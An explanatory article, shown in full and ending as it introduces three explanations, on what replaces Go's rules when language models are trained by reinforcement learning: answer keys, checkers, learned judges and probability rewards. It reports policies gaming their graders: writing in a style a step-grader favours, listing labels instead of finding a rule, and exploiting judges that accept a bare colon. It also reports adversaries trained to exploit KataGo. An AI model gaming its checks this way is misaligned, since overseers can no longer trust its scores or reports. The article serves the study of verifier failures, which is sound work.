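# What can replace Go's rules when AI learns to reason about open-ended problems

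## What Go's rules provide and general questions lack

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Its best-known successes came in board games. In March 2016, the company DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human examples and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

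Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar way. They often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check grades the model's answers, so the results depend on the check. The rules of Go let a computer play any game to its end and determine without error who won. Most questions in medicine, history, business or public policy have no such rules, and researchers have tried substitutes including answer keys, software tests, proof checkers, later events and the judgments of other models. Go's rules serve several purposes, and a substitute may serve only some of them.

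### The game and the terms

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones that the opponent completely surrounds are removed, and a rule against repetition (ko) forbids certain recaptures. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Go programs usually train under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives players one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. White receives a few extra points for moving second.

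In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing moves, or the model being trained to choose them. The *reward* is the number the policy is trained to increase, which in Go is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The *environment* is the task together with whatever responds to the policy's actions and issues the reward. The *simulator* is the part of the environment that computes the result of each action. In Go, it takes a position and a move and returns the next position. A *verifier* is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. An *oracle* is a verifier that is always right about the question actually asked. For example, the code that scores a finished game of Go is an oracle for who won.

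Even in Go, somebody had to define winning in a form a machine could use. Human players end a game largely by agreement. Both can see that a stray stone deep in enemy territory is doomed, and they remove it without playing out the capture. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring because human scoring has no well-defined result when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They scored the tournament games under Chinese rules. The written statement of what counts as success is called the *specification*, and it may differ from what people had in mind.

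### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f_θ(s). The input s is the board with its recent history, and θ is the parameters. The output p assigns a probability to each possible move, and v estimates the current player's chance of winning. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

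Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations using Monte-Carlo tree search. Each simulation walks down a tree of possible continuations, and at every position s it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q(s,a) is the average of the network's evaluations over earlier simulations that went through that move. U(s,a) is a bonus proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)), where P(s,a) is the probability the network first gave the move and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus therefore favours moves with a high initial probability and few visits. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's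 initial probabilities, p.

The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, a practice known as *self-play*. The rules then supply the result z, which is +1 from the winner's side and −1 from the loser's, and the program stores the position, π and z for every move. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, −πᵀ log p pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and c‖θ‖² discourages large parameters. The improved network guides a stronger search, which plays better games and so produces better training data. In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games, and a new candidate replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 evaluation games. AlphaZero, the 2018 version that also mastered chess and shogi, dropped this test and used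 the newest network to generate the games, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In this loop, the network learns mostly from its own output, improved by search. Only the rules come from outside. The search uses them to compute positions exactly, and they determine the result z.

The first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating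 it within the first 24 hours of training. When determining the correct final result takes almost no computation, that result seems to be a better training target than agreement with experts.

One shortcut could cause scoring errors. To save computing time, the program resigned games that looked clearly lost, so the result depended on the network's estimate instead of the final board. A premature resignation produces both of the mistakes a verifier can make. The side that resigned would have won but is scored as the loser, which is a *false negative*, a right attempt that the verifier rejects. Its opponent is wrongly scored as the winner, which is a *false positive*, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. (Silver and colleagues call all such games false positives because they are testing for lost games.) The researchers turned resignation off in 10% of self-play games, played those to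 the end, and set the resignation threshold to keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%. They could measure the shortcut's error rate because the full check was still available, though it required longer games.

### The separate jobs of the rules

Most basically, Go's rules define the legal moves. A program can list every legal move from any position, so the search wastes no effort on meaningless actions and the policy cannot raise its reward by breaking the rules.

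The rules also determine the next position exactly, so a simulated line of play is as accurate thirty moves deep as it is one move deep. This makes long lookahead worthwhile. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

Go's rules also determine when a game ends and how to score it, without anyone having to judge style or intention. Two consecutive passes end the game, and AlphaGo Zero's designers added a limit of 722 moves, so every game produces a result within a known time.

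Self-play builds on the rules to provide an endless supply of new problems at the right difficulty. The policy plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is equally strong at every stage of training. Since each game has a winner and a loser, the reward continues to separate better play from worse as the policy improves. AlphaGo Zero added random variation to the choice of moves so that the games would differ from one another. It also used eight versions of each position, since the rules treat rotated and reflected boards alike.

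All this takes little time. A search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, and the three-day run went from random play to superhuman strength without human intervention.

### Which jobs learning can take over

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of the game instead of the exact rules. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as working without predefined game rules, with self-play otherwise much as in AlphaZero. But MuZero's network learns from games to predict what follows from a move, and a game of Go needs something to enforce the rules and declare a winner. A learned model can therefore replace the simulator for looking ahead, while the outcomes still come from the real game.

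QZero uses no lookahead in training. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a single network to estimate a value Q(s,a) for each move a in position s. Apart from a term that encourages variety in play, the target for that value is the move's immediate reward minus the value of the next position to the opponent, since whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. In Go the reward arrives only when the game ends, so information about winning has to travel backwards from the final position, one move at a time, through the network's own estimates.

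This made the start of training unstable. In three attempts to train from random parameters, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage, in which the target for every move was the final result of its game, and all three attempts succeeded. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense, because a network that learns mainly from its own estimates needs verified results early on, and near enough to each move, to make those estimates reflect the game.

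QZero needs no model of Go in the sense that it never uses the rules to simulate hypothetical moves, but it still needs them for every move it actually plays. Its environment, an adapted open-source Go program, blocks illegal moves, returns the next position, signals the end of the game and computes the Tromp-Taylor score. Liu and Wang had to choose how to turn that score into a reward. They used sign(score) × (5 + 2 log₁₀(1 + |score|)), which mostly rewards winning and gives a little weight to the margin, because earlier Go programs had tended to stop contesting points once the result was hard to change.

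After five months on seven consumer graphics cards, QZero settled at the rank of 5-dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo points. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network without search, which is rated about 2,200. Top human professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips for self-play alone, so we can infer little about the two methods from the gap between the programs. The experiment shows that a program can learn strong amateur Go without looking ahead, provided that something else referees every game.

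### What a perfect score leaves uncertified

Go's rules are an oracle only for finished games. They determine who won, but they don't verify the network's estimate v for an unfinished position. That estimate is a prediction fitted to the positions that came up in self-play, and training will only ever visit a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where such predictions fail in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by a loop like AlphaZero's. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it by nearly the same method. The adversary played only against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network but couldn't access its parameters. It started with random play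 against weak, early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It kept a small corner free of KataGo's stones and left scattered stones of its own in the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones kept that area from counting as KataGo's territory, although human players would normally have agreed that those stones were dead. The verifier correctly applied the rules KataGo had trained under, and KataGo misplayed the game as those rules define it.

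The next experiment found a different weakness, one that can't be dismissed as a quirk of computer scoring. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, which left its strength about the same, and then trained a new adversary. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group, which is disastrous under any scoring convention.

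| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-pass | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Ring-capture | With the passing defence | None | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| Ring-capture | With the passing defence | 4,096 simulations | 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) |
| Ring-capture | Original | 10 million simulations | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversaries lose even to amateurs, so their success against KataGo comes from one defect in it rather than from general skill. Human experts have learned the ring-capture strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Judging by the last row of the table, more search helps KataGo, but not enough, probably because the search uses the same faulty estimates to decide which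 lines to explore.

Self-play equivalent to more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor had not removed the defect. An idealised form of self-play converges in theory on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a policy that plays only copies of itself is corrected only for mistakes those copies exploit, and a copy with the same defect seldom exploits it. Wang and colleagues report that the core vulnerability also survived training KataGo on games against the attack. A correct verdict on every game played makes a policy very good at the kind of game it plays, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on how well it generalises.

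The rules also made it possible to find the defect. Because they score any game between any two players, Wang and colleagues could search for failures automatically, and nobody had to argue about whether KataGo had lost. An equally bad error could go unnoticed for a long time on a question whose answers can't be scored this way.

### A question without a rule book

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques might help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Much reasoning concerns problems with far less structure.

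Suppose a city council asks a language model whether to charge drivers to enter the centre. Improving the model's answers by AlphaGo Zero's method would require something to do each job that the rules do in Go. There is no list of legal moves. An answer might propose a flat fee, a fee that varies by the hour, an exemption for residents, more buses, or a trial period first, and no rule determines which steps in the argument are permissible. No rule computes the next position either. Engineers can build a traffic simulation, but its output depends on assumptions about how drivers, shops and politicians will react, and a language model trained against it would learn what scores well in the simulation, whether or not it would work in the city.

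There is also no defined end, as there is in Go. Traffic might fall in the first month and come back in the third year as people change jobs and move house, and no rule sets when to measure the result. Nor is there an agreed score, since a resident with asthma, a shopkeeper and a delivery driver could agree on every measurement and still rank the results differently. Even if someone imposed a set of weights, they would have nothing to compare the result with, because the city either introduces the charge or does not, and nobody can observe the same city in the same years under the other choice. Self-play does little to solve these problems. Two copies of a model can argue opposite sides and be evenly matched, but that helps only if there is a way to decide who won. Research on debate between models tries to provide one.

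Some parts of the question can be checked. Sensors count cars, so next year's count will show whether a forecast of it was right. Training could make a model good at those parts without improving the judgement needed to turn them into a recommendation. Historical questions can be even harder to check. Historians can argue from evidence about whether a general war would have broken out in 1914 if the assassin in Sarajevo had missed, but no future event will settle the matter.

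### Verifiability as a predictor of progress

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy judges whether a task resembles Go in the ways that matter for training by asking whether a program can practise it. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. Go meets all three conditions, but the congestion charge meets none of them, since the city cannot be reset, one attempt takes years, and no automated process scores it. For such tasks, Karpathy writes, ability has to come from generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation. He thinks this is why language models advance quickly in mathematics and code and lag in creative and strategic work.

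These conditions determine whether training can run at all, but not whether the reward measures the right thing. For example, Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes time spent watching videos, along with mathematics and code. A computer can measure viewing time perfectly, but a system that maximises it may still serve its viewers badly.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns the same idea into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

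- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the verdict can rank solutions by degree.

Finished games of Go have the first four properties. They lack the fifth, a graded score, because each game ends only in a win or a loss. But Wei notes that averaging many yes-or-no verdicts gives a graded score, and AlphaGo Zero's estimate v works much like such an average. The fourth property holds for whole games but not for single moves, because a brilliant move in a lost game gets the same −1 as the blunders around it. AlphaGo Zero depends on its search to distinguish the good moves from the bad.

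This law is loose, because nobody has a unit of verifiability with which to test the proportion. Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. He adds that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few less verifiable tasks for comparison. His proposed mechanism, that fast and accurate verdicts allow many informative training updates, is more convincing.

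### When checking is harder than solving

The law draws on a common intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

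A more general objection to the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from the theory of computation. That intuition owes much to NP, a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence about problems in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is also quick, but there is no known quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

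A verifier can reject any submission that lacks a demonstration of its correctness. For example, it can require the author to supply the two primes along with their product, or to write a program so simple that anyone can see it will stop. Checking becomes easy again when a short demonstration exists and the author can find it, but the verifier will produce false negatives, because it also rejects correct answers submitted without one.

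The reply is weaker when training pushes against the check. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, so if answers with well-hidden flaws are easier to produce than sound ones, the policy will drift towards the flawed answers. How easily a claim can be checked then depends largely on its form. Once somebody points out a security hole in a piece of software, others can usually confirm it quickly. But confirming and repairing any number of holes can't establish that none remain, because that claim covers every possible input. Similarly, it takes almost no time to verify that KataGo lost a game, but nobody can check that it evaluates every position correctly, even with perfect rules.

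Preparation can also make answers easier to check. Wei points out that a competition math problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and that a programming exercise is quick to mark with test cases that have ample coverage. For a request such as "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, though a marker would still have to look up anyone missing from it. Once people have done this work for a problem, they can automatically score as many attempts at it as training needs.

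## Answer keys in mathematics and other subjects

An answer key is the simplest preparation of this kind. Somebody stores the right final answer to each question, and a program compares the model's answer with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) to Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe, but credits DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most open reasoning models now use the same approach.

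### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with a simpler version, R1-Zero. It started with a *base model*, a language model before reinforcement learning, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate written examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero's reward came entirely from fixed rules. One rule checked accuracy, by matching the final answer to a maths problem or by running the code written for a programming problem. Another checked that the response kept its reasoning separate from its answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

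Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark. AI Paper Delta's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a summary of the research paper, says the benchmark was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the score before training was 15.6%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports DeepSeek's claim that the model also learned strategies no human example had prescribed, such as checking its own working.

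R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) traces the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The accuracy rule didn't discourage mixing, because a right answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

For R1, DeepSeek added more stages. It first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with the same kinds of rule and an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it had the model generate many responses, kept the best, mixed them with material on other tasks, and fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of request and added rewards from a neural network that predicts which responses people prefer. R1 scored 79.8% on the benchmark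 where R1-Zero had scored 77.9%, so the extra stages improved readability and general usefulness much more than competition mathematics.

### From a verdict to an update

RLVR repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses to one question.
2. A checker extracts the final answer from each response, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the key. Response i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
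3. Training scores each response against the rest of its group.
4. An update makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek's method for the last two steps is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It computes an *advantage* for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε).

The mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Earlier methods trained a separate network to predict how well the policy would do on a question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids training that network.

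The update then works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a response. For each token, let q be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write out the quantity that training raises, which is the average over all tokens of

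min(q·Aᵢ, clip(q, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·Aᵢ),

minus a penalty for drifting away from a saved copy of the starting model. The clip function holds q between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. When the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability helps until q reaches 1 + δ and gains nothing after that, so a single lucky response can't change the policy very much.

Suppose the question is "What is 49 divided by 98?", the key is 1/2, and the policy's four responses end in 1/2, 0.5, 2 and 1/3. A correct checker accepts the first two. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the accepted responses get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones get −1. A checker that just compares strings of characters accepts only 1/2, which lowers the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

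| Final answer | Reward from a correct checker | Advantage | Reward from a string matcher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with the string matcher pushes the policy away from 0.5 just as strongly as from 2. This affects the whole response, because every token in it shares one advantage. GRPO has no search like AlphaGo Zero's to separate good steps from bad ones, so it relies on good steps appearing more often in successful responses than in failed ones.

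If all four responses had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even with a perfect checker, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out. Unlike the opponent in self-play, a stored list of questions doesn't get harder as the policy improves, so somebody has to add harder questions once the policy can answer the ones on the list.

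### How often answer checkers are wrong

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they nearly always reject a right answer rather than accept a wrong one. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) of at least 0.99 and an average recall (the share of right answers that are accepted) of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checker rejects 42% to 65% of right answers. A program can convert between fractions and decimals by fixed rules, but no short list of rules would let it recognize that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer.

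Even in mathematics, whether a correct answer is accepted can depend on how the checking software is set up. One audit in the survey tested checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written in different forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. The audit also found that one checker's rules accepted any answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more.

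Cai and colleagues compared how a rule-based checker and a language model graded 500 answers to the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model made by Alibaba.

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Language model | 81 of 500 | 168 of 500 |

These are shares of all 500 answers, which included both right and wrong ones, so the judge must have accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, and the rules must have rejected more than a tenth of the right ones. One problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672, although it equals the key, 448/15625. Another problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the sum and then printed one empty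 answer box after another, and the judge accepted the response.

Cai and colleagues say their judge sees the problem and the solution, and they don't mention giving it the answer key. If it didn't have the key, that may explain some of its leniency, but judges that do have the key can also be lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that some accept a response that is just a colon, and that with such tricks the average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Not all learned checkers are lenient. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test set but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

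These differences also affect training. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Cai and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rule-based checker, but only to 29.6% with the judge. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the rules raised the average from 12.6% to 15.9%, while the judge lowered it to 8.7%. At least in mathematics, training evidently works much better with a rule that wrongly rejects a tenth of answers than with a judge that wrongly accepts a third.

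A compromise is to run the rules first and have a small language model recheck only the answers they reject. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a checker built this way, raised scores after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. But xVerify, another trained checker, improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points, even though it classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker.

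### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil who divides 49 by 98 might cross out the 9 in both numbers and simplify 4/8 to 1/2, which matches the answer key. In GRPO, a response that did this would get the same advantage as one that divided both numbers by 49, and the update would make the crossing-out more likely. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong argument can get the reward even more easily, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

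Whether this counts as a verifier error depends on what the reward is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether the final answer is correct, the checker made no error. If it is meant to measure valid reasoning, Gupta and Joshi would class the response as a false positive, and no improvement in answer matching would remove it.

The best defence of answer keys is that bad methods fail when the questions vary. Crossing out the 9s turns 29/98 into 2/8, which is wrong, so over thousands of fractions the sound method gets far more reward. This works only if the questions expose the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that sometimes failed to do this. Models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they assigned the right labels. After RLVR, models often listed the labels case by case instead of finding a rule, and one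 did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

An obvious remedy is to grade each step. An answer key holds only final answers, so a trained model has to do this grading, and it makes errors of its own. In one experiment from the survey, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a step-grader when researchers rephrased its responses. The policy had partly learned to write in a style that the grader scored highly. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the reward process needs more work before the model's reasoning and results are reliable, according to Nature Asia.

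### What a key can cover

Unlike Go's rules, which can score any finished game, an answer key can score only questions whose answers somebody has already found. Training on a key therefore cannot directly reward a discovery, and it penalises the model for a correct answer when the key is wrong. Correct answers are marked wrong fairly often. Gupta and Joshi cite a study which found that 16.4% of the answers a checker had marked wrong were correct, and had been rejected either because the key was incomplete or because the comparison with it had failed.

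A policy could still surpass the people who wrote its answer key. Someone who learns algebra from solved exercises can solve problems that aren't in the book, and a policy might do the same. But that ability would come from generalisation, and nobody could use the key to check whether the policy had solved the new problems correctly.

An answer key also requires a question with one accepted answer. A key could give the year a city introduced a congestion charge, or the legal test a court applied in a particular case, but not whether the charge was wise. Much of law, medicine and history falls in between, with settled answers that people can phrase in many ways.

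### Law, medicine and the sciences

General-Reasoner (Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the matching rules with a small trained verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developers trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters, using data generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent. This verifier sees the question, the key and the policy's answer. It doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is much easier than that of a judge with no key. General-Reasoner's reward also subtracts points for answers in the wrong format and for answers whose length differs from the key's.

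The trained policy, General-Reasoner-7B, scores 58.7% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects, compared with 47.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model scores higher in law (35.2% versus 25.1%), health (56.6% versus 50.4%) and history (47.8% versus 38.3%).

Zhou and colleagues' own method, VeriFree, needs no verifier at all. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x. A program then discards the policy's answer, puts the stored answer y* in its place, and computes how likely the policy was to write y* at that point. That probability is the reward. If only one string of characters counts as right, this is the same reward as exact matching on average:

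Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z).

The left side multiplies the probability that the policy π writes each possible answer y by the reward for that answer, which is 1 for y* and 0 otherwise, and adds up the results. Ordinary RLVR estimates this sum by sampling one answer and scoring it 0 or 1. VeriFree calculates the sum directly, so its updates have less random variation.

VeriFree has the same weakness as the string matcher. Suppose the answer key for 49 divided by 98 is 1/2 and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write 1/2 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.35. The reasoning leads to a right answer 95% of the time, but VeriFree gives it a reward of only 0.6. When Zhou and colleagues gave the method several equivalent keys for each maths problem, the results improved only slightly, so the loss may be small in mathematics. It could be greater for answers in ordinary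 language.

The update also trains the policy to write the stored answer, and VeriFree gives this part the same weight, π(y* | x, z). Zhou and colleagues explain why with a problem about apples, where the stored answer is 6 but the reasoning ends in a total of 7. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, would still train the policy at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which might teach it to give answers that don't follow from its working. VeriFree gives this training little weight, because a policy that has just reasoned its way to 7 is unlikely to write 6.

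The next table shows results on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent. The verifier in the third column is General-Reasoner's.

| Subject | Before training | Trained with the verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| Health | 60.4 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| History | 47.2 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| Law | 31.4 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| All subjects | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

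Both methods help in every subject listed, and neither is clearly better outside mathematics. But the questions cover only a narrow part of law and medicine. Zhou and colleagues kept only the roughly 61,000 training questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens, and tested with multiple-choice questions because those are easy to mark. A lawyer advising a client has to notice which facts matter and say what remains uncertain, and that can't be marked against an answer of six tokens.

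RLPR, a similar method, bases its reward on the average probability of the answer key's tokens. VeriFree's reward is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, but their average is 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's score ranked a response that humans had labeled right above one they had labeled wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. Probability rewards still score correct paraphrases too low. Published scores for the same method also differ with the grader used in the final test.

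### Whether training adds abilities

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on their data with all the mathematics removed, and its scores on maths benchmarks still rose. Either the training taught reasoning skills that carry over to mathematics, or the base model could already do the mathematics and training made it do so more reliably. Researchers disagree about which of these effects RLVR mostly has.

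In the best-known case for the second view, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k grew, the base models caught up and then often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning that its base model could already produce, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

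GRPO's formula partly supports this view. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time. In all other groups the advantages are zero, so when a problem is far beyond the base model, its own answer key almost never has any effect.

Later work disputes the conclusion in two ways. Wen and colleagues (2025) object to the measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, and a base model given hundreds of attempts gets credit for lucky guesses and faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. A language model graded the reasoning, so the result depends on that grader's accuracy. ProRL (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and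 reported problems that the trained model solved but the base model failed however many attempts it had.

Cai and colleagues measured pass@1 and pass@8 before and after training with a rule-based checker, though they were studying a different question. They drew 16 responses to each problem and computed pass@k as 1 − C(16 − c, k) / C(16, k), where c is the number of correct responses and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

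| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@8 before | pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 54.7 | 66.2 |

The smallest Qwen model looks like a clear case of sharpening. Its pass@1 rose by 11.3 points and its pass@8 by only 2.9. On MATH-500 after training, it scored 69.4% with one attempt and 69.6% with eight, so its attempts at a given problem nearly always succeeded or failed together. The last two models gained more at pass@8 than at pass@1, which sharpening alone doesn't explain well. But eight attempts are too few to show whether training did more than sharpen, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' comparison often needed many more to match the trained ones.

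Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives some probability to every string, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any answer. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero only sharpened random play, since its untrained network could have played any legal move. It became superhuman because each round of training made better moves likely enough for the next round to find. RLVR could improve a model in the same way if it had a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, and if the policy kept trying new approaches. With a fixed answer key and a policy whose attempts grow more alike, improvement is likely to stop much sooner.

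Sharpening is more useful when people will use the model without a checker, because a model that is right on the first attempt is then far more useful than one that is right somewhere in a hundred attempts. With a checker, people can sample the base model many times and keep an answer that passes.

### Gains from random rewards

A rise in benchmark scores may also have little to do with the answer key. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were given for correct answers. Random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo2 models and made some of them worse. Even for Qwen, the gain largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model.

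Random rewards favour no answer over any other, so on average their advantages cancel out. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains.

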